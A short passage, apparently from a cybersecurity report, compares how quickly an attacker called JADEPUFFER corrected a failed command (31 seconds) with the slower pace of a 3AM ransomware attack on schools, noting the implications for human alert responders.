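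JADEPUFFER made its correction in 31 seconds, so a person answering alerts might be too slow. The attacks by established ransomware groups have so far left defenders more time. In the 3AM case, another command followed a failed one within about a minute, but nine days passed between the first recorded credential theft, from the schools' backup system, and the encryption of the schools' machines.
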